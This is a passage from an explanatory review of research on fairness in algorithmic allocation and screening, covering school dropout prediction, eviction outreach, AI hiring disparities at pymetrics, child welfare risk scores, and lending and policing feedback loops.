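The drawback is that struggling students in successful districts get no extra help. About 10% of the students in the test data had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not flagged by the school data. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have more staff time to spare, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

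The study also does not show that more money for the five schools would raise their graduation rates. District data could predict dropout because poor families live in those districts, whatever the schools do. Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle is finding help that works, not finding the students who need it.

### When individual prediction is worth its cost

Two members of the Wisconsin team later asked when the result should hold elsewhere. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways an agency can spend a fixed budget. It can pay to predict each person's need and help the neediest people, or it can use free statistics to find the neediest schools or neighborhoods and help people there.

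Suppose half of all students need help, and money spent on the others is wasted. The agency can afford to help a tenth of all students.

- If every school has the same mix, half the money spent on any school is wasted. A perfect prediction is worth buying unless it costs more than half the budget.
- If schools range evenly from 10% to 90% of students who don't need help, the neediest tenth of schools average 14%. A perfect prediction is then worth buying only if it costs less than 14% of the budget.

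In a simple version of the model, where the agency helps everyone in the schools it chooses, the wasted share is

r × (1 − g × (1 − b)),

where r is the share of all people who don't need help, b is the share of people the budget covers, and g is the spread between schools, from 0 (all the same) to 1. In the unequal case above, this gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14. If the budget covered half of all students, the agency would have to include less needy schools, and the waste would rise to 30%. Individual prediction is therefore most useful where inequality between places is low and the budget is large.

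Shirali and colleagues applied the full model to family incomes in US school districts, assuming that prediction costs 20% of the budget. Choosing districts worked better in the Los Angeles area and New York State, while individual prediction worked better in Utah, where districts were more alike.

The result depends on the 20%, which was an assumption. A state that already has every student's records and has built the software pays little to score one more student. The full model also assumes that local administrators can recognize their best-off 30% of students and leave them out at no cost, which makes choosing districts look better than it might be in practice. Where administrators cannot do that, the agency can justify ignoring individuals only if districts differ more or prediction costs more.

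### A segregated city where individual targeting won

Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, tested both approaches on eviction in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Outreach workers there go door to door to tell tenants about help. They can visit every rental property in the neighborhoods with the most evictions, or only the properties that a model rates as high risk, which requires more travel between neighborhoods.

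The researchers used records and risk scores for 26,770 properties and assumed that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%. With a budget big enough to visit every property in three neighborhoods of St. Louis County, individual targeting would prevent 67 evictions, compared with 12 from visiting whole neighborhoods. Individual targeting lost its clear advantage only when the budget was small, travel between neighborhoods was extremely expensive, and workers had to visit properties in strict order of risk.

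St. Louis is segregated by race and income, but high-risk properties were scattered across many neighborhoods. Only about 7% of properties in the city and 11% in the county were high risk, so workers who knocked on every door spent most of their time on households that were not at high risk. In Wisconsin, by contrast, about a third of the students in the group chosen using school data did not graduate on time. An agency therefore needs to check how concentrated the particular problem is, which a segregation index, such as the dissimilarity index, does not measure.

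The St. Louis figures are projections, because nobody has compared the two kinds of outreach in the field. But they are based on real locations and eviction records, and the gap between 67 and 12 is so wide that small errors in the assumptions would not reverse it.

Even where individual prediction works, improving it may be a poor use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studied 274,515 German jobseekers and a model that predicted how long each would be unemployed. The model explained only 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If job centers interviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, they would reach 28% of those who stayed out of work for more than a year. Interviewing 25% would reach 56%.

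The researchers compare two ways to find more of these people with a prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain from interviewing more people) / (gain from a better model).

A ratio of 2 means the agency should pay up to twice as much for a small increase in interviews as for an equally small increase in the model's accuracy. In theory, the ratio is above 1 when the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency has no more places than there are people in need. Better prediction matters most when an agency starts with no useful model or already has a nearly perfect one. In the German data, a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off people than the complex model.

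Later work also suggests that rough information is often enough. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) shows that very coarse estimates of how much each place would benefit can lead to a nearly ideal division of aid. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that where inequality is high, delaying help to improve predictions can do more harm than good. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), choosing people at random may be best when strict privacy rules or a tiny budget make useful targeting impossible.

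### Auditing places as well as people

All these studies use districts or neighborhoods to find people in need. Tang and colleagues want fairness researchers to measure conditions in such places because those conditions can be unjust in themselves. They define a social determinant by three requirements.

- It belongs to a context, such as a neighborhood or institution, and everyone in that context shares it. School funding qualifies, but an applicant's race does not.
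- Social forces, such as public spending or institutional policy, largely explain why it differs between contexts. Air pollution qualifies. A zip code does not, because it is only a label. Nobody can improve a zip code, but a government can improve the air or the schools inside it.
- If it is an average over people, the boundary around them must not depend on who they are. The racial make-up of a zip code qualifies, because postal routes set the boundaries. The racial make-up of a redlined district does not, because the mapmakers drew the lines by race.

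The boundary requirement is hard to apply because officials who draw school district lines may also consider residents' wealth or race, and an auditor would have to research each map's history to find out.

Tang and colleagues propose a metric called social determinant parity, which compares an algorithm's predictions or outcomes between places with different conditions instead of between demographic groups. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a college that uses a lower cut-off for group B so that it accepts 300 applicants from each group.

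| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded schools | 280 of 800 (35%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| Poorly funded schools | 20 of 200 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| All schools | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |

Demographic parity holds exactly, but the college accepts applicants from well-funded schools at more than twice the rate of other applicants. Applicants from group A at poorly funded schools have the lowest chance of admission. An auditor who compared only the two groups would miss both facts.

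Like demographic parity, the new metric does not identify the cause of a gap. DEWS would fail the metric because it flagged more students in poor districts, which an early warning system should do if those students need more help.

### The evidence for looking at places

Tang and colleagues offer evidence that grouping people by race and sex alone hides differences between places. Using 2023 census data, they divided California into areas of at least 100,000 people and grouped these by the Area Deprivation Index. The median income of Black women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A metric based only on race and sex would treat all these women as one group.

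The gap is real, but the method accounts for part of its size. The researchers used the Neighborhood Atlas index, whose scores depend almost entirely on home values and income, so the areas it ranks as deprived will contain people with low incomes. Women with higher incomes can also choose to live in better-off areas, so the figures do not show how much the place affects what a woman earns.

The other evidence concerns breast cancer screening at OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system that uses the same screening guideline everywhere. Among white women, those in the most deprived quarter of the index scale had their first screening on average more than three years later than those in the least deprived quarter. To estimate the effect of this delay, Tang and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in each kind of area, with cancer appearing at national rates for each age. They then distributed 10,000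 screenings and counted a cancer as detected early if the person's first screening came no later than the cancer.

When the poor area received all the screenings and kept its existing pattern of screening ages, the simulation produced 1,367 early detections. When people there were screened at the same ages as people in the rich area, it produced 1,461, or 7% more. The simulation assumes that everyone continues with regular screenings after the first. It does not identify which policy would lead women in poor areas to come earlier, and the researchers make no causal claim. It gives a rough idea of how much closing the gap in screening ages might help.

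### When a racial quota meets unequal regions

The researchers also proved a theorem about college admissions. In their model, applicants come from a rich region and a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Students from the rich region are better prepared, and within each region race makes no difference to preparation. A selective college reserves places for minority applicants, at least in proportion to their share of all applicants. (US courts do not allow such quotas, so the model tests an idea and does not describe current practice.)

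According to the theorem, majority applicants from the poor region will need higher scores than minority applicants from the rich region unless the gap in preparation between the regions is wide enough. Tang and colleagues therefore conclude that the quota becomes more likely to harm disadvantaged majority applicants as the poor region's schools improve.

Suppose the college accepts 20% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants from each region. If the top 20% in the rich region score at least 80 and the top 10% in the poor region score at least 75, a minority applicant from the rich region needs 80 and a majority applicant from the poor region needs 75. If the poor region's schools then improve until its top 10% score at least 85, the majority applicant needs 85 and is now at a disadvantage compared with the minority applicant from the rich region.

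The conclusion changes if the college instead uses one cut-off for each racial group, as in the table above. The majority cut-off is then higher regardless of how good the poor region's schools are, because the college fills at least a proportional number of places from a less prepared pool of minority applicants. A quota based only on race can hurt poor majority applicants under either rule, but whether progress makes this more likely depends on how the college fills the quota.

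### What an audit of places would miss

The theorem assumes that race makes no difference to preparation within a region. Tang and colleagues chose this assumption partly to reject the idea that race affects the ability to learn. But it also rules out discrimination inside a region, such as a teacher who treats Black and white students in the same class differently. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that such discrimination matters and leave it out to keep the mathematics manageable.

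The Wisconsin data give the assumption some support. The model that used only school and district facts predicted graduation accurately for non-white students as a group, without data on individual students' race. But in a segregated state, so many non-white students attend the same schools that the effects of place and race are hard to separate. The audits of employers, which found racial gaps in callbacks for identical résumés, are evidence against the assumption. If employers in two equally prosperous areas all favored white-sounding names, an auditor who compared only the areas would miss the discrimination. The evidence therefore supports measuring both place and race.

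Tang and colleagues answer the objection that a social determinant is technically just another sensitive attribute, so existing methods can handle it. They reply that those methods try to keep a predictor fair between demographic groups when conditions change from place to place, whereas their own aim is to find out what those conditions are and whom they harm. The objection is right about the arithmetic, since social determinant parity is demographic parity computed on a different column of the data. The possible remedies differ, however, because a government can raise a school's funding but cannot change a student's race.

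The other objection is that causal models already capture social determinants, because they include the effects of race on schooling and income. The reply to this one is stronger. An arrow from race to education may stand for neighborhood wealth or access to good schools, but the calculation estimates what would happen if a person's race were different, not if the schools were better. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of race on graduation would not have shown Wisconsin's legislators what $20 million for struggling districts could achieve.

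## How does disadvantage add up across systems and over time?

Social determinant parity, like the older metrics, describes one algorithm at one moment. But people face many decisions, and losing out in one can make it harder to succeed in the next. Sociologists call this cumulative disadvantage. A girl at a weak school may get lower grades, then miss out on a good college and a good first job, even if the college and the employer treat her fairly. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite process among scientists, in which early recognition helped them win money and positions that brought more recognition.

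Small gaps between groups compound over successive selections. Suppose people go through three selections in a row, for college, a first job and a promotion, and each one selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B. An auditor of any single stage would find that B's success rate is 0.9 times A's, which looks like a minor gap. After all three stages, 12.5% of A and 9.1% of B remain, a ratio of 0.73. Measuring that ratio requires linking the college's records with the employers'.

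### One vendor and 156 employers

Linked records are rare, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, uses an unusually large set from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants for other companies. The data cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. An algorithmic monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, as these employers did.

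Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant and recommends those above 0.5. The models recommended about 58% of applications. Since the average position attracted 2,404 applications, recruiters are unlikely to look at anyone the software does not recommend. The company keeps each person's results for 330 days, so someone who applies to a second client within that time usually gets a new score based on the old results.

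### Adverse impact and the pooled average

Adverse impact is the US legal term for a selection process that passes one group at a much lower rate than another. Federal guidelines use the four-fifths rule, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most successful group and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. The researchers also required the gap to be statistically significant, meaning that

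z = gap / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

had to be at least 1.96. Here p is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants. If a model recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.1, so the position shows adverse impact. With the same rates but only 40 applicants in each group, z is 1.3 and it does not.

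Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled applications to all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Pooling the new data gives the same result. The models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest.

US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did this and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). These counts are corrected for the false alarms that hundreds of tests produce. Without the correction, the shares are 17.6% and 8.5%.

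An average can hide a few bad cases among many mild ones. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 60% of white applicants for each of ten jobs, but 57% of Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth. If every job attracts the same number of applications, the pooled rates are 60% and 54.3%, a ratio of 0.9, while the ratio for the tenth job is 0.5. Opposite gaps can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Complete cancellation was probably uncommon in the researchers' data, since white applicants faced adverse impact in only 4 of 877 positions.

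### What the 25.87% and 14.74% count

The study's most quoted figures are shares of applications, though Stanford HAI presents them as shares of applicants. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% (39,986) went to positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 14.74% (115,317). The shares of people who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants.

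The figures include many applications that the models recommended, so they are not counts of rejections either. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants (7.5% of their total) and 29,320 from Asian applicants (3.8%) would have gone forward.

The results leave out the 60% of applicants who did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted adverse impact, because they had to exclude positions with too few known applicants. They use the four-fifths rule as a benchmark, and failing it does not prove that anyone broke the law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, and London was the most common city. Even under US law, adverse impact may start an investigation but does not settle it, and the researchers could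 not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

The researchers also do not know why the gaps arose, since the games do not ask about race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview (Smith 2026, *Q&A*) that behavior in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone living in poverty may have good reason to avoid risks. Bana also suspected that the models were trained on employees who were not very diverse.

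Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on these findings. The company had, however, given the researchers its data under an agreement that barred it from vetoing their conclusions.

### Rejection everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues asked whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, 6.25% (0.5⁴) of people who apply to all four are rejected by all four. If they all use the same model, it rejects the same people each time, so 50% are rejected by all four. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so auditors can't distinguish the two cases by examining a single employer.

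Of the 35,712 people who made exactly four applications through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation. The models rejected about 42% of applications, so if the decisions were independent, about 3% of these people would have received none. This benchmark is rough because some positions were much more selective than others. The researchers built a better one from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and the observed share of people with no recommendation was higher than that benchmark for every number of applications. Among people with ten applications, 4% received no recommendation, compared with the 0.1% expected from independent coin flips. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people.

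When several employers rejected the same person, they had rarely used the same model. Although 42 models served more than one employer, few applicants were assessed by the same model at two of them. More often, different models seem to have given similar weight to the same stored game data.

Independence is a demanding benchmark, however, because a person poorly suited to office work may be rejected by four careful, unconnected employers. To test whether that happens elsewhere, Bommasani and colleagues used the 83,000 made-up applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 large US companies. Rejections there followed the independent pattern. For example, among applicants with four applications, 33.3% would be expected to hear from nobody under independence, and 28.9% actually heard from nobody.

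That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues wrote the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for the companies to agree about. Real applicants differ, and those differences may explain some of the excess at pymetrics. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' ability, and Bana told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from companies sharing a vendor.

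Software allows one test that would be impossible with human recruiters, because a model gives the same answer every time. The team asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants on 495 models and obtained results for 939 people. Each of them got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so the software shut nobody out of every kind of job. Because nobody applies for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually screened that person. Within that range, a person would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

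### From a hotline call to foster care

Different companies make hiring decisions in parallel, but in other systems one official's decision determines which cases the next official sees. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied more than 200,000 reports of child abuse or neglect in Michigan from 2008 to 2019. A screener takes the hotline call, which usually lasts about 15 minutes, and decides whether to order an investigation. If so, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care.

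The researchers compared Black and white children who faced the same risk of maltreatment if they stayed at home. That risk is hard to observe, because nobody knows what would have happened at home to a child who was taken away. To estimate it, the researchers used the fact that the agency assigns cases to officials almost at random. Officials who remove almost no children therefore have cases similar to everyone else's, and what later happens to the Black and white children in those cases indicates the risk for all Black and white children in the system. Where no official had a removal rate of zero, the researchers extrapolated from those with the lowest rates.

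Screeners sent calls about Black children to investigation at a rate 5 percentage points (8%) higher than calls about white children at the same risk. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care at a rate 1.7 percentage points (50%) higher, although they had more information than the screeners and up to 30 days to decide. Working backward from these figures gives roughly the following results for 10,000 calls about each group.

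| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Investigated | 6,250 (62.5%) | 6,750 (67.5%) |
| Placed in foster care | 213 (3.4% of those investigated) | 344 (5.1% of those investigated) |

The gap in the table is 131 children. Baron and colleagues' direct estimate of the overall gap, 1.1 percentage points or 55%, would be about 110 children. They attribute 13% to 19% of the gap to the screeners, and the table shows why they give a range. If screeners treated both groups alike but investigators did not change, 25 fewer Black children would enter foster care, which is 19% of the gap. If investigators already treated the groups alike, the screeners' 500 extra investigations would lead to only 17 placements, or 13% of the gap. An audit of investigators alone would miss the screeners' contribution because it would take the pool of investigated families as given.

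It is less clear which children are worse off. The disparity was almost entirely among high-risk children, with 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children in that group entering foster care. Earlier research in Michigan found that high-risk children did better in foster care, so white children may be harmed by being left at home too often. By the study's rough calculation, lowering the placement rate for Black children to the white rate could widen the racial gap in adult criminal convictions by 10%. A disparity can therefore grow from stage to stage without each step further harming the same group.

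The study also relies on a proxy, counting a child as at risk if a new investigation followed within six months. Teachers' and neighbors' willingness to report a family may depend on its race, but the researchers found similar results with other measures. They did not study the first stage, the decision to call the hotline, because most callers do not work for the agency.

### When a decision changes the person

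A decision can also change the people it is about. A borrower who repays a loan improves their credit record, and one who falls behind damages it. In 2018 Lydia Liu and colleagues modeled one round of lending to test whether meeting fairness metrics helps a disadvantaged group after the decision. According to the summary in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, they found that requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity (equal approval rates among qualified people in each group) can leave the disadvantaged group worse off than an unconstrained lender would.

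An invented example shows how. Each person has a score equal to their percentage chance of repaying. Repaying a loan raises the score by 5 points, and paying late lowers it by 10. A loan therefore changes a borrower's score on average by

5 × π − 10 × (1 − π),

where π is the chance of repaying. This is +3.5 points for someone with a 90% chance, +0.5 for someone with a 70% chance and −2.5 for someone with a 50% chance. Loans help on average only above two thirds. Group A has 50 people with a 90% chance, 30 with a 70% chance and 20 with a 50% chance. In group B, the numbers are 20, 30 and 50.

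| Lowest chance of repaying that the bank accepts | Loans in A | Loans in B | Average change in A's score | Average change in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 20 | +1.75 | +0.70 |
| 70% | 80 | 50 | +1.90 | +0.85 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | +1.40 | −0.40 |

Suppose the bank starts with the 90% cut-off and must then give B as many loans as A. It lends to 50 people in B instead of 20, and B's average gain rises from 0.70 to 0.85. Suppose instead that the bank starts with the 70% cut-off. To match A's 80 loans, it must also lend to 30 people in B who are as likely to pay late as on time, and B's average gain falls from 0.85 to 0.10. Demographic parity holds in both cases but hurts B in the second, so an auditor must know how loans affect borrowers to tell whether it helps or harms them.

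### Changing the consequences instead of the cut-off

In *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, Aurora Zhang and Anette Hosoi extend this kind of model over time and assume that the bank must use the same cut-off for both groups, as US lending law generally requires. They prove that if group A starts with the higher average and has at least as large a share of its people as B does at every level above the cut-off, A's average will rise by at least as much as B's. (The theorem also assumes that nobody's score reaches the top or bottom of the scale.) In the table, every cut-off widens the original 12-point gap between the groups by 1.05 to 1.8 points. Zhang and Hosoi describe conditions under which any cut-off either perpetuates inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other.

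They therefore also consider changing what happens after the decision, a quantitative version of Green's structural response. In the example, a law might reduce late fees so that borrowers lose 2.5 points instead of 10 for paying late. If the bank lends to everyone, A's average then rises by 3.2 points and B's by 2.3, so the gap widens by 0.9 points. If the law reduces the fees only for group B, A gains 1.4, B gains 2.3 and the gap narrows by 0.9.

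Zhang and Hosoi found that even a policymaker who cares more about the total benefit than about equality may prefer to help only the disadvantaged group. The example suggests this is because more people in B pay late, so lower fees add 2.7 points to B's average but only 1.8 to A's. If the change costs the same for either group, it does more good in B. This depends on the bank lending to people who are likely to pay late. With the 70% cut-off, lower fees would do more for A.

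### How patrols produce their own evidence

Lending decisions change the borrower. Predictive policing can create a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its later input, even when its decisions change only the crime records. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled the first more heavily, so the records list 60 crimes there and 40 in the second. The department has ten patrols, and each finds five crimes a month in either neighborhood.

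1. The software forecasts crime from the records and rates the first neighborhood as more dangerous.
2. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the forecast, it sends six to the first neighborhood and four to the second.
3. The patrols find 30 crimes in the first and 20 in the second. The records now show 90 and 60, so the first neighborhood still has 60% of recorded crime. However many months pass, the data never reveal that the neighborhoods are alike.
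4. If the department instead sends all ten patrols to the neighborhood with the higher forecast, they find 50 crimes there and none in the other. The first neighborhood's share of recorded crime rises to 73% after a month and 94% after a year.

An auditor who compares each forecast with the following month's records will conclude that the software was right. Dividing the number of crimes found by the number of patrols would expose the error in step 3, since each patrol found five crimes in both neighborhoods. This check would not work in step 4, because nobody patrolled the second neighborhood. Residents' crime reports can slow the loop because they enter the records without a patrol, but residents of some areas are less likely to report crimes.

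### How far the evidence reaches

The results proved for the lending and policing models depend on assumptions that may not describe real borrowers or police departments, and small changes in those assumptions can change the results. Zhang and Hosoi report that Williams and Kolter used a loan model much like Liu's, with a slightly different rule for updating scores. Williams and Kolter found that unconstrained lending can increase inequality, while fairness constraints sometimes bring the groups together. Zhang and Hosoi's rule assumes that a rejected applicant's prospects stay the same, but someone who cannot get a mortgage may keep paying rent while others build wealth.

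Zhang and Hosoi also ran their model on US mortgage records combined with loan data from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. This gives the simulation a realistic starting population. But the model's rule still determines how that population changes, so the simulation cannot show that the rule is correct.

For predictive policing, the evidence that the software starts from distorted records is stronger than the evidence that it creates a runaway feedback loop. Richardson and colleagues reviewed police software trained on data from periods of suspected misconduct, and their findings make it likely that the records were distorted. To show a runaway loop, researchers would also need to know where the software sent patrols and how much crime occurred in the places patrols left.

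Researchers have better evidence about individual steps in this process than about the whole. The car-parts audit suggested that a first job makes the next callback more likely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research, including a field experiment, indicating that long unemployment reduces a person's chance of an interview. If so, people rejected everywhere they apply in one job search could find the next search harder. Researchers cannot test this with the pymetrics data, which record the software's recommendations but not who got a job.

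Researchers could test the lending models directly where a bank uses a fixed cut-off. They would compare the later credit records of applicants just above and just below it, the method Perdomo and colleagues used to study Wisconsin's high-risk label. If applicants just above the cut-off ended up with worse credit, lowering it to equalize approval rates would probably hurt the people it was meant to help. If they ended up with better credit, the harm described in Liu's model would not apply at that bank's cut-off.

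## What do interviews, observation and co-design show that metrics do not?

The Michigan study measured how much more often screeners sent calls about Black children to investigation, but not what the screeners considered during those 15-minute calls. To learn that, researchers have to watch people work, ask them about it, or read records of what they said. Several teams have done this in child welfare agencies that use risk scores. Other researchers have run randomized trials of similar scores, so readers can compare what workers say about the software with what happened to children.

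### How fieldwork becomes evidence

Interviews record how people explain their own work. In ethnography, a researcher spends months or years inside an organization and takes notes on what people do there. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), for example, draws on two years in one child welfare agency. Transcript analysis starts from a word-for-word record of real conversations. In co-design, people who use a system help plan it, and researchers treat their proposals and disagreements as data.

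Researchers usually turn this material into findings by coding it. They attach a short label to each passage, such as "doubts the person who reported the family", group similar labels into themes, and check the themes against the text. Thirteen interviews and observations in Pennsylvania, described below, produced more than 1,500 labels.

Interviews with thirteen people cannot show how common an opinion is, so sample size is a poor test of this kind of evidence. Better tests are whether the researchers saw the decision itself or heard about it later, whether more than one person coded the material, and whether anyone looked for cases that did not fit the findings. People may also behave differently when they know they are being studied. It also matters who was left out, since interviews with caseworkers cannot show how a parent felt when an investigator came to the door.

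### Caseworkers and their scores in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county had recently introduced software that uses 460 facts from child welfare and public benefits records to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being removed from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20.

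As part of a larger randomized trial, some teams could see the scores and others could not. The county also filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Research assistants transcribed them and timed each stage of the discussion. The researchers did the qualitative analysis twice, independently, and settled disagreements through written memos.

Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They looked up the family's history, read the new report, discussed it and formed a view. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that.

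When the score matched the team's view, nobody questioned it. Scores in the middle of the scale, which ran from 1 to 20, frustrated people. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Another called such scores useless. The same screen showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which could have helped the teams set a cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

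When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the software instead of reconsidering. They gave three kinds of explanation:

- The software relies too much on the past. A family with no record can get a low score even if a child has just been hurt. One team closed a report despite a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns.
- It gives too much weight to particular risks, especially alcohol. One team thought a score was too high because the software could not take into account that the parents had been sober for two weeks.
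- It lacks context, such as whether the person reporting is trustworthy, which adults the child lives with, or whether a social worker is already visiting.

Some of these explanations were guesses, because few caseworkers knew how the software worked. Several assumed that it used parents' criminal records, which it did not. An accuracy metric would count each departure from the score as a good or bad judgment about a child. The transcripts show that some caseworkers who departed from the score misunderstood the software, which the county could correct with better training.

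The researchers found only two reports on which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to take unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to ask colleagues to look into an allegation of sexual abuse that it had been about to close.

A statistical test also found no significant link between scores and decisions, but 207 reports are too few to rule one out. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the odds of investigation for a child scoring 20 could be from about one-seventh to three times the odds for a child scoring 1. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they record teams reading a score and keeping their decision. However, the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The study also covers only one county, soon after the software arrived, and its teams may since have learned to use the scores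 differently.

### What call screeners did in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to score the risk that a child will enter foster care or that someone will report the family again. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, interviewed families and observed call screeners there for the 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Eubanks objected that the tool drew on records of public services, which poor families use more than rich ones, and worried that the county might one day let the software decide alone. The county replied that its workers always make the decision.

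*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) tested what would happen if the software decided alone. It compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, the tool's own "high risk" range. Shortly before the paper came out, the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for the same child. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with corrected records.

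| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
| Workers with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

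The main finding still held after the correction. The tool alone would have produced a gap more than twice as large as the workers did. But the last row, which the researchers do not emphasize, shows that the gap was about as large before the tool was introduced as after, so workers may simply have kept deciding much as they always had.

To find out how workers departed from the tool, the team visited the call center in July 2021. They watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors in sessions of about three hours and encouraged them to think aloud. They then interviewed each person, showed them figures like those in the table and asked them to explain the figures. The workers said they judged the whole report and adjusted for what the tool got wrong. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked a family's criminal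 and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and who said that a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today."

This might explain the smaller gap. If Black families have longer official records, a worker who discounts old entries will lower the estimated risk for Black children more than for white children, without considering race. But the interviews cannot confirm this. The decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, and by 2021 the county was using a second version of the tool, which no longer counted public assistance. The workers were therefore interpreting statistics about earlier decisions, some of which other people may have made. They also had a reason to prefer an explanation that reflected well on their profession.

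The interviews did help with a different question, whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. The tool scored higher in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but the workers scored higher in the corrected data (50.4% to 48.4%). Both comparisons count an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or someone soon reported the family again. The workers told the researchers they were not trying to predict those events. Stapleton and colleagues now say nobody can tell from these figures which is more accurate. A better dataset would not settle the question either, because the workers do not define a correct decision the way these figures do.

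### A trial that measured injuries

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used an outcome that did not depend on the agency's own decisions. In another large Colorado county, they ran a randomized trial of a similar tool, designed by the same research center as Douglas County's. Over 17 months, teams could see the scores of some families but not others, and the researchers linked 4,681 children to statewide hospital records.

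Children whose scores were available to the team went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or 0.03 fewer per child from an average of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

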